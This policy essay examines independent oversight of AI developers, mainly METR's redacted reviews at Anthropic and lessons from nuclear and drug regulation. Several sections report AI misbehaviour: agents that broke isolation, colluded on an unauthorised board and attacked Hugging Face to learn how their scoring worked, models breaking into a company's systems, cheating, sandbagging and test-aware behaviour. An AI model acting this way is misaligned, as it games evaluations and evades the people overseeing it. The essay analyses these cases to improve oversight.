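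However, a company may confirm reassuring remarks more readily than embarrassing ones, so readers would need to know which attestations Apollo asked for and did not get.

Mowshowitz complains that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge. His complaint is strongest where an assessor's findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, as he says Goodfire's will. Having four assessors is an advantage only if some of them examine the same evidence, because otherwise readers still depend on one organisation's judgement for each conclusion.

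### Access and control before October

The embedded team's contract is easier to judge beside the terms on which METR did its other work at Anthropic.

| METR's work | Published | What METR could see | Anthropic's power over the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test of Claude Opus 5.5 before release | September 2026 | The model, for ten business days | Could review and edit the summary |
| Review of the Risk Report's section on misalignment | October 2026 | Anthropic's internal version of the report | Could veto the review or redact any part |
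| Assessment of how far AI speeds up research | November 2026 | Eleven weeks of internal data and interviews | Could redact any non-public information |

METR (2026) calls its test of Claude Opus 5.5 preliminary. METR wanted to know whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, so it gave the model five tasks, including a restricted version of a competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. It did not try to determine whether Anthropic had complied with any threshold in its policies or whether the model was aligned. Someone who heard only that METR had evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 might easily assume it had done both.

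Anthropic had the most power over the misalignment review but barely used it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic made no redactions and that METR changed none of its conclusions during the company's review. But the reviewers describe their work as relatively lightweight, since they relied only on one internal document. Anthropic used its powers much more heavily on the assessment of AI research, for which METR had seen far more. The two cases suggest that better access doesn't automatically give the public better evidence, because a reviewer who sees more secrets has more to report that the company will want to remove.

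### Eleven weeks of Anthropic's data

The assessment of AI research is separate from the embedded programme and, according to McCandlish, began well before the programme did. From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of further AI. If each model helps build the next one sooner, dangerous abilities could appear before anyone has prepared for them. METR published the findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

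Anthropic let METR see test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power, records of how efficient its training methods had become, and staff surveys. METR also held about fifteen interviews with important staff, with an agreed scope that excluded especially sensitive topics. Two of Anthropic's best-informed researchers on the subject often met the METR team and did some of the analysis. The company refused a small number of requests, according to passages of the assessment quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

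According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models itself. Even a review this deep therefore depended on the company's own records of how its models had performed.

METR's main public measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, which METR describes as about two years of progress at the earlier rate in a single year.

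| Estimate | Multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's published document on Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| METR's main analysis of test scores | 1.9 (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's analyses with other assumptions about the tests' difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not be a surprise |

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that the first two figures differ because METR added data from new, unreleased Anthropic models. Three of these models had finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR dated unreleased models by when most Anthropic employees could use them. People who follow only product launches would have missed these models, which staff could already use to develop the next ones. Mowshowitz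 says someone with only the public data could argue that progress had jumped once and the underlying pace had not changed.

### How firm the estimate is

The 95 per cent interval makes the result look more certain than it is. Brinsa points out that the interval covers uncertainty in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. The result also depends on how much harder a difficult test is than an easy one, which nobody knows exactly. METR's alternative assumptions about this gave figures from 1.1 (almost no acceleration) to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

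METR gives reasons it might be wrong in either direction. The index uses tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on open-ended work. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace afterwards look fast. But some growth rates had recently risen further, and the index has sometimes understated how much more useful models had become in practice.

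The share of the acceleration that AI caused is also hard to estimate. METR is confident that faster growth in training computing power was not responsible. It roughly estimates that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026, though other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

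Staff gave a much larger number in informal polls on Slack, a messaging service, reporting that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence. The voters put little effort into their answers, and a person who works faster doesn't speed up the company by the same amount. An experiment that takes an hour to write may still wait days for computing power, and it may fail.

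METR saw no convincing evidence that shortages of data, computing power or new ideas would slow progress over the next 12 months. It was not confident, because its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times as it received more information.

Members of the METR team disagreed about the main estimate, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. A company assessing itself might have published only a single figure. Because METR disclosed its doubts, readers can see how little they can rely on the exact number, and they have a reason to trust METR's account.

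### What Anthropic removed

METR sent Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic let METR publish its highest-level conclusions about risk freely, but removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them. METR had negotiated the right to tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

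METR wrote that the public would have to rely on its judgement more than METR considered ideal. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine them. A specialist with a different view of AI progress might have drawn a different conclusion from the same evidence.

McCandlish defended the redactions the same day. He wrote that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information and risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster," which would worsen the danger METR was worried about. He acknowledged the trade-off that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said he thought the company had made the right call, but that it was still weighing the costs and benefits.

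He describes a real danger. If Anthropic has found a way to make AI research much faster, publishing the method would help companies with weaker safeguards. But the same argument could justify removing almost anything about how Anthropic develops its models, and Anthropic itself made each decision about what to remove.

The embedded team's terms might not have made much difference. Under them, METR could have objected publicly to individual redactions, and Anthropic would have had to fit each one into a category fixed in advance. But if those categories include training methods and computing power, most of the missing evidence might still have been left out.

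### The disputed threshold

On the same day, METR also published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought those models might plausibly have crossed the threshold meant to give early warning of AI speeding up its own development.

The disagreement was about how close AI had come to doubling the speed of Anthropic's research. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic said publicly in August that AI made its research significantly faster but, in its view, not yet twice as fast. In the private version, which METR also read, Anthropic's central estimate was a factor of just under two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that it "seems plausible" that the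 true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Anthropic's public statement could be accurate and still mislead readers. Someone who read that the factor was below two might reasonably have imagined 1.4 and concluded that the threshold was not close. METR found that the public version understated the acceleration overall, which it could show only because it had both versions. Testing the released models would not have revealed the difference.

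METR had found a similar problem in the same part of the previous Risk Report. In May, METR (2026) agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but said that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR was persuaded instead by later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. It also warned that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do the research alone. By November, METR thought that AI was probably already speeding up research in this way.

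In both reviews METR accepted Anthropic's verdict on the risk but criticised how the company had supported it. METR does not seem to have been holding back to avoid offending its host, since the criticisms were specific and embarrassing, and it expected Anthropic to change the published February report in response to the first of them.

Whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold by October depends partly on how much of the speed-up is attributed to AI. If the pace had doubled and AI caused 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone had raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate, just short of a doubling. If the pace had tripled, the same share would put it at 2.6 times the old rate. Both figures are within the range that METR said would not surprise it. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who read her colleagues' report, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

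McCandlish promised that Anthropic would soon publish its own analysis of how fast it was progressing and where it stood under the Responsible Scaling Policy. That same month, the company declared in the filing for its share sale that the threshold had been crossed. METR's finding may have hastened the declaration.

### How much to believe when the evidence is missing

Readers of METR's assessment can examine the trend in test scores, but they have to decide how far to trust METR on much of the rest. Bayes' rule shows how that trust affects what they conclude. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two readers each start out 30 per cent confident that Anthropic's progress has accelerated substantially. The first thinks METR would report a substantial acceleration 85 per cent of the time if there was one and 15 per cent of the time if there wasn't. After reading that METR found one, that reader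 is 71 per cent confident. The second accepts the 85 per cent figure but suspects that METR, whose donors worry about catastrophic risks, would report a substantial acceleration half the time even if there was none. That reader ends up 42 per cent confident.

If the evidence were public, the two readers could set aside their opinions of METR and argue about the data. Rethinking the same published pages is unlikely to settle their disagreement. Researchers with access to the original forms found mislabelled cases in Study 329, and METR found Anthropic's miscounted survey answer in much the same way. Nobody outside METR and Anthropic can now check METR's own analysis for similar mistakes.

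Before it began its review, METR considered a clear acceleration unlikely, because ideas usually become harder to find and progress depends heavily on computing power. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had also predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to Mowshowitz. The hidden evidence must have impressed people who were inclined to be sceptical, and a reviewer's conclusion is more believable when the evidence changed its mind than when it reports what it always expected.

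Anthropic's interests are harder to interpret. It let METR publish the verdict even though it was awkward for a company whose chief executive was asking everyone to slow down. But rapid progress also appeals to investors, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. McCandlish's statement that many of METR's conclusions matched his own therefore adds less support than an admission that could only hurt the company.

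A second reviewer could help more. If another organisation saw the full report and the underlying data and reached the same conclusion, readers would no longer depend on one team's judgement, and Anthropic's rivals would learn nothing new. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress obtain the full report and, following the journalist Kelsey Piper, that it subpoena Anthropic. Congress might not keep the secrets as well as a small group of specialists would, but it could see them without the company's permission.

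### What METR found in the Hugging Face records

METR also investigated the July attack on Hugging Face. METR's *Featured Research* lists the result, dated 26 August, as a "brief independent investigation" of the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration.

METR reported that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. The records suggested to METR that the main purpose was to learn how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

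This last finding matters because the remedy depends on the cause. If the agents had simply found an unprotected answer key, OpenAI could have fixed the problem by restricting access to it. Agents that break into another company to learn how their work is scored may have picked up the habit in training, and tighter security would not remove it. Outsiders could not have determined the cause from the evidence at Hugging Face, which showed what the agents did but little of their reasoning.

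The size of the record also helps explain why the investigators used other AI agents to search it. One person spending a minute on each of 70,000 messages and files would need about 29 working weeks, and METR published less than six weeks after OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers. AI agents can search everything in time, but they might miss subtle cases a person would catch. Krell's worry about six people at Anthropic applies here too, since a reviewer with employee-level access has to rely on either samples or AI searches.

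METR could have done flawless work on this attack and still not learned of most of the other losses of control that California alleges. A team already inside OpenAI, with access to its incident records, would have had a better chance of learning about them.

### When the tests themselves mislead

Access and freedom to publish can't make up for a weak test. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure. One general reason is that once models pass nearly all of a test, it can no longer separate a good model from a better one. Harder tests take longer to build, and people must first do the tasks to show how difficult they are. A reviewer may then have to rely on surveys and interviews, which gave METR a figure of 12 when its best estimate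 was about 2.

Rare behaviour is hard to find even with a good test. Suppose a model tries to sabotage its developer's work in one task out of every 1,000. The chance of seeing no attempt in 500 independent test runs is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61 per cent. A reviewer would need about 3,000 runs to reduce that chance to 5 per cent.

The calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. If it recognised half the tests and behaved perfectly in those, the reviewer would need about 6,000 runs. If it recognised all of them, no number of clean runs would show how it behaves elsewhere. METR raised this concern when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR accepted that the risk was low, but thought the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the evidence.

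Sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities, is just as hard to rule out. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it used AI to search the model's written reasoning for signs of sandbagging. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), it concluded that the model was unlikely to be underperforming deliberately, and it also found many cases of cheating. This method works only while a model's written reasoning reflects how it reaches its answers. METR expected that extending its approach to more capable models would take considerable work.

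METR also gave OpenAI a list of questions, called an assurance checklist, and OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its results were not misleading. The public could see that METR was reassured, but METR had to take some of the answers on the company's word. Reviewers with employee-level access could check such answers against training records and ask the engineers who ran the training. They could also look at how a model behaves in the company's everyday work, where there is no test for it to recognise, if the company keeps complete records of that work and lets reviewers read them.

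## Which nuclear and pharmaceutical arrangements carry over to AI?

A drug company has to give the FDA its trial data because it cannot sell the drug without the agency's approval. METR, by contrast, had to negotiate for everything it saw at Anthropic. Many researchers want AI to borrow from older industries, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics object that AI has far more uses than nuclear weapons, is harder to detect and develops unpredictably. Hatz replies that the comparison can still be useful, because it is worth knowing when a policy that worked for one technology would fail for another. Asking what each arrangement depended on helps to find this out.

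| Arrangement | What made it work | Does AI meet the condition? |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator separate from the promoter | Legal power to refuse, and staff who can judge the evidence | Not in the United States, where the federal testers lack the power |
| Operator peer inspection | One owner's accident costs all the others money | Only weakly |
| Shared incident reporting | Similar machines, and owners who lose little by telling one another | The first, but not the second |
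| Advance registration of tests | A gatekeeper who rejects unregistered tests, and tests too big to hide | Neither so far |
| Regulator access to raw data | No sale without approval | No, and the danger can come before any sale |
| Independent reanalysis | Available data and enough qualified outsiders | Few outsiders and mostly secret data, but repeat tests are cheap |

### A regulator separate from the promoter

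Separating the NRC from the promotion of nuclear power did not make it a good regulator, and Japan's new authority became more credible only when it began turning companies down. An American AI regulator would need the same power. CAISI, which tests models for the US government, lacks that power and belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes industry.

In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) thinks moving CAISI elsewhere would achieve little. The president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, so any agency's attitude to AI will depend on which party is in power. Thomas would instead create a private nonprofit body like FINRA, which writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency. AI developers would have to join the new body, its rules would have legal force, and only its own board could remove a board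 member.

Google endorsed this structure in June 2026. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a similar standards body on 14 July (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*). According to Thomas, Bloomberg then reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for such a body. The accord that President Trump and six companies signed in September did not create it.

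A leading developer's support for a regulator that developers would partly run is a reason for suspicion. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) argues that standards written by industry lack credibility and can undermine better ones. It calls for an independent board to keep audit standards up to date, as such bodies do in nuclear energy, aviation, accounting and medicines. Thomas tries to prevent capture by giving independent members two or three more seats than industry, and by letting the supervising agency write a rule itself if the body fails to. But a new independent member would need approval from most industry members, so the companies could jointly keep out anyone they expected to be strict.

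ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from an American advocacy group, gives the government a larger role. A federal regulator would set minimum standards that could never be lowered. It could also intervene in an emergency, subject to prompt court review. A developer could still weaken its own framework, as Anthropic did in February 2026, but not below the federal minimum.

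The government has already stopped a model without such a law. Thomas describes how the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic disable its Fable 5 model, then lifted them after informal negotiations. Because the government applied no published standard, outsiders could not tell from either decision whether the model was safe.

Any of these bodies would need expert staff. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine inspection systems, almost all American. Governments did more of the checking themselves where failures could hurt outsiders, the risks were uncertain, and checking was costly or involved secrets. The study did not measure which systems work best. Its authors estimate that a country like the United States would need hundreds of public staff for AI, compared with about 1,800 for aviation. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer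 earns roughly $1 million a year, so 200 of them would cost $200 million a year. He doubts that Congress would pay civil servants that much, and would fund the private body he proposes by charging companies that supply computing power.

### Peer inspection without a shared fate

American reactor owners accept INPO's inspections because, as an executive told Claims Journal (2010), "we sink or swim together". The commentator Reddy argues that the law making them share the cost of a severe accident gave them a strong reason to watch one another. Inspections can also pay for themselves by preventing emergency shutdowns. INPO's Jeff Place says in Camacho (2026), *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, that recovering from even a simple one costs about $10 million.

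AI companies are much less affected by one another's failures than nuclear operators are. A catastrophe would probably bring strict rules for all of them, but no law makes Google pay for OpenAI's accident, and a smaller failure might send OpenAI's customers to Google. Preventing failures also saves an AI developer less money day to day, because a model with a weak safeguard usually keeps running and bringing in revenue.

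INPO is struggling to recruit young companies. Of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors, only one had joined INPO's programme for suppliers by April 2026, according to Camacho. Scott Morris, a consultant and former NRC employee, said newcomers had not seen the benefits and were more likely to regard INPO as red tape. AI developers resemble these start-ups more than they resemble the electricity companies of 1980, most of which had no competitors in their own regions.

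Camacho also reports that the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, calls INPO's inspections far more intrusive than his own agency's. Nieh has cited the industry's strong safety culture to justify plans for fewer government inspections. That inference is risky because INPO could not make Peach Bottom's managers act until the NRC had shut the plant. An AI version of INPO could likewise give legislators an excuse to weaken the regulator it depends on.

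Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, draw a more hopeful lesson from nuclear power and aviation. They argue that voluntary bodies can apply companies' own expertise to new risks, and they address some of their recommendations to the Frontier Model Forum. To copy INPO, however, the Forum would have to send one developer's engineers to inspect another developer, where they would see the secrets their employer most wants. Competition law is another obstacle, because rivals who agree to delay a product may look like a cartel. Thomas wants Congress to exempt cooperation on safety from that law.

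Thomas thinks rivalry could partly replace shared fate. Each rule burdens some developers more than others, so some company will usually want it enforced. Rivals may be strict inspectors, but they also have a reason to exaggerate one another's faults. The body he proposes would therefore employ its own examiners and borrow company engineers only to help draft rules.

Legislators could also create a shared fate by making all developers contribute to compensation when one causes a catastrophe. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), which draws partly on nuclear liability, proposes that developers document their safety work so that courts can establish who was responsible. Pooled liability would give careful companies a reason to demand the same records from careless ones.

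### Incident reports that help rivals

Before the Three Mile Island accident, nobody sent other plant owners the warning from Davis-Besse. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations now collects operating data from around the world and passes the lessons to its members. AI developers could also learn from one another's failures, because they test similar systems in similar ways. Anthropic's models first broke into a real company's systems during tests in April 2026, three months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. A warning during those months might have helped OpenAI, but only if Anthropic had noticed the problem by then.

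But a detailed report on how a model escaped may reveal how the company trains or tests its models and help attackers copy the method. Thomas proposes a standing committee of safety officers from all the developers that can communicate directly with the new body's board. He takes the idea from the organisation that oversees the reliability of North America's electricity grid. Officers who approve safety tests might also need a licence from the body. They would keep the licence if they changed jobs, so an employer would have less power over them.

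Such a committee could make models safer without making any company's claims more believable, much as INPO's secret ratings do for reactors. It could publish how many incidents of each type a company had reported, without the technical details. Companies that looked hardest for incidents would appear worst unless examiners also checked how thoroughly each company looked.

### Registering tests that cost almost nothing

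Medical journals could require drug companies to register their trials because the companies needed to publish in them. A large trial is also hard to hide, since it involves hundreds of patients and years of work. AI developers publish test results on their own websites, so no editor can reject them. They can also run another test in minutes, which makes an unreported test easier to hide.

Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, shows how much freedom this gives a tester. She tested whether language models exhibit anchoring, the human habit of letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate. She ran 2,430 versions of the experiment, varying the model, its instructions and the treatment of extreme answers, among other things. Depending on the version, the models showed strong anchoring, none or the reverse. Someone could have picked three models that agreed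 and presented their agreement as proof that the result was robust.

A developer could use the same freedom to get around a register. It could try fifty versions of a test for dangerous abilities, register one in which its model did badly, and run that version again as if for the first time. Vaccaro proposes that researchers disclose how many versions they have already tried and on which models. The developer's computers can record every run automatically, so a reviewer with access to complete logs could check the disclosure. In this respect a register of AI tests could be better than the medical one, which relies on sponsors to enter their trials.

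The contents of an entry matter too. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard, warns that developers may report only tests run with a model's safeguards on, which make the model look less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed the safeguards. *Declare and Justify* (2024) argues that developers should state the assumptions behind their tests, for example that the model was trying its best. An entry that named the exact version tested and listed these assumptions would give critics specific claims to challenge.

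Models also change much faster than drugs. A drug is the same molecule throughout its trials, but Manheim and colleagues point out that ChatGPT switched underlying models and gained the ability to handle images within a year. A register would need a rule on which changes require a new entry. It would also need to keep test questions secret, because a model that had seen them in training would pass without having the skill. To commit to its plan without revealing the questions, a developer could deposit the plan with a regulator or publish a hash, a short code computed from the document, which would no longer match if anyone changed a word.

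*Reproducibility* (2025) calls for compulsory registration of AI research and acknowledges that journals and conferences would have to agree. It also reports that researchers who register their studies find the work slower and more stressful but still recommend registration. But journals have no power over a developer's safety report, so only a regulator or a large customer, such as a government, could require registration as the medical editors did in 2005.

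### Access to raw data when the danger comes early

The FDA's approval system suits products that are dangerous mainly when people use them. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) objects, as Apollo does, that AI can do harm before release. An approval rule that applied only at release would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face.

Thomas would deal with this by requiring models to pass safety tests even if only the developer's staff will use them. Examiners would also audit the developer's work from the selection of training data onwards. Regulators in other dangerous industries already have broad access. In the comparison by Stein and colleagues, officials could demand information at any time in aviation, medical devices and nuclear plant cybersecurity, but in electricity grid cybersecurity only if they suspected a problem.

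Stein and colleagues conclude that officials, or experts they appoint, should run the tests that require access to a model's inner workings or to national secrets. Private firms could check a company's management and security under public supervision. American practice in 2026 was nearly the opposite, since METR, a private nonprofit, produced the most revealing reviews of Anthropic's internal data.

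Even a regulator with all the data would need to know what result should count as a failure. The FDA can compare deaths and symptoms in two groups of patients, and nuclear engineers can estimate how often a core will melt, but nobody has agreed on a unit for how much a model increases the risk of a biological attack. In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan look to nuclear energy and aviation for the basic elements of AI risk management. Those industries can calculate many risks from the known failure rates of valves and engines, but AI regulators have no such rates for an attack that has never happened.

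### What cheap repetition can establish

Researchers who reanalysed Study 329 fourteen years after its publication could not rerun the trial on the same patients. An outside team with access to an AI model and the original instructions could repeat a test the same afternoon. It could also run the test thousands more times, or vary the wording to see whether the result changed.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much such repetition is worth. Suppose a model that gives a harmful answer in a proportion p of tests is too dangerous, and one that does so half as often is acceptable. A run of tests with no harmful answers is evidence for the acceptable model. To make the odds of the dangerous one k times smaller, a tester needs about:

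number of clean tests = 2 × ln(k) / p

If the dangerous failure rate is one in 100, about 460 tests without a failure reduce the odds that the system fails that often tenfold, and any developer can run that many. If the rate is one in 100,000, the same reduction takes about 460,000 tests. Kaur compares this with medicine, where regulators learned from disasters such as thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects, that a small trial without injuries proves little about rare ones. People in medicine kept using trials but learned to calculate what each could show.

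A skilled attack can replace many routine tests. In an illustration by Kaur, an attack succeeds 90 per cent of the time against a dangerous model and 10 per cent of the time against a safe one. A single failed attack then cuts the odds of danger by a factor of nine, as much as about 4,400 routine tests would when the dangerous rate is one in 1,000. But an attack that works equally well on safe and dangerous models provides no evidence of danger or safety when it fails, whatever its success rate. These calculations assume that the tests are independent and that the model does not recognise them.

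People skilled at testing AI models by attacking them are scarce. Brundage and colleagues propose certificates at several levels and in several specialities, along with legal protection for people who test models in good faith. Stein and colleagues suggest that reviewers develop their methods on openly available models and then apply them to closed ones. AISI warns that even with more reviewers, independent tests cannot give confident assurance that a system is safe.

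AI developers also lose more than drug companies when outsiders publish their data. A patent stops rivals from copying a new drug after they read about its trials, but many of a developer's training methods are trade secrets that lose their value once rivals know them. Outsiders will therefore usually have to reanalyze AI evidence in confidence. The Infuse review, in which Yale gave the same company data to two separate teams, is a better model than the open release of Study 329.

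### One claim under four checks

Suppose a developer announces that no model has crossed its threshold for automating AI research. Its framework sets the threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of the developer's research, much as Anthropic's does. The developer measures the pace in five ways and gets results from 1.6 to 2.4 times the old rate. It publishes the 1.6 figure, which comes from its released models' test scores.

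**Registration** would have required the developer to state, before seeing any results, which measure it would use, which models it would include and what result would count as crossing the threshold. If it had named test scores, outsiders would know that it hadn't picked the lowest of five numbers after seeing them all. They still wouldn't know whether test scores are a good guide to the speed of research, or whether the developer had left a model off the register.

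**Access to raw data** would let a regulator see the other four measures. The regulator might also learn from the logs that staff had been using an unreleased model since April, and that including it raised the figure from 1.6 to 1.9. But the regulator could not tell from the logs how fast the research would have gone without AI, which the threshold depends on. Some of the increase might have come from hiring or extra computing power.

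An outside verdict would give the public a judgement from someone who did not gain from the answer. The reviewer might conclude that AI had raised the pace to between 1.4 and 2.5 times the old rate, so the developer could not honestly rule out having crossed the threshold. Another qualified team might give a different range, and either verdict would apply only to that June's models.

**A fixed consequence** would settle in advance what the developer must do. For example, if the top of the reviewer's range exceeded 2, the developer would have to stop using new models for research until it had stronger protections. It could not respond to an awkward finding by rewriting its rules. But those protections could still be insufficient, and a doubling could be the wrong threshold.

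A fixed consequence also gives the developer more reason to deny that a model has crossed the threshold. The invented numbers below show the effect on an outsider who starts out 60 per cent confident that no model has crossed it. The second and third columns give the chance that the outsider hears "not crossed" from the developer or, in the last row, from the reviewer.

| Checks in place | If no model has crossed | If one has | Justified confidence after hearing it |
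|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 70% | 67% |
| Fixed consequence only | 95% | 85% | 63% |
| Registration only | 95% | 50% | 74% |
| Registration and raw-data access | 95% | 30% | 83% |
| Registration, raw-data access and an outside verdict | 90% | 15% | 90% |

By itself, the fixed consequence makes the developer's claim less believable than it would be with no checks at all, because the developer has more to lose by admitting that a model has crossed the threshold. The developer's reluctance matters less if an outside reviewer decides whether the model has crossed it. But the developer would then have a strong reason to pressure the reviewer, so it would matter even more who appoints and pays the reviewer.
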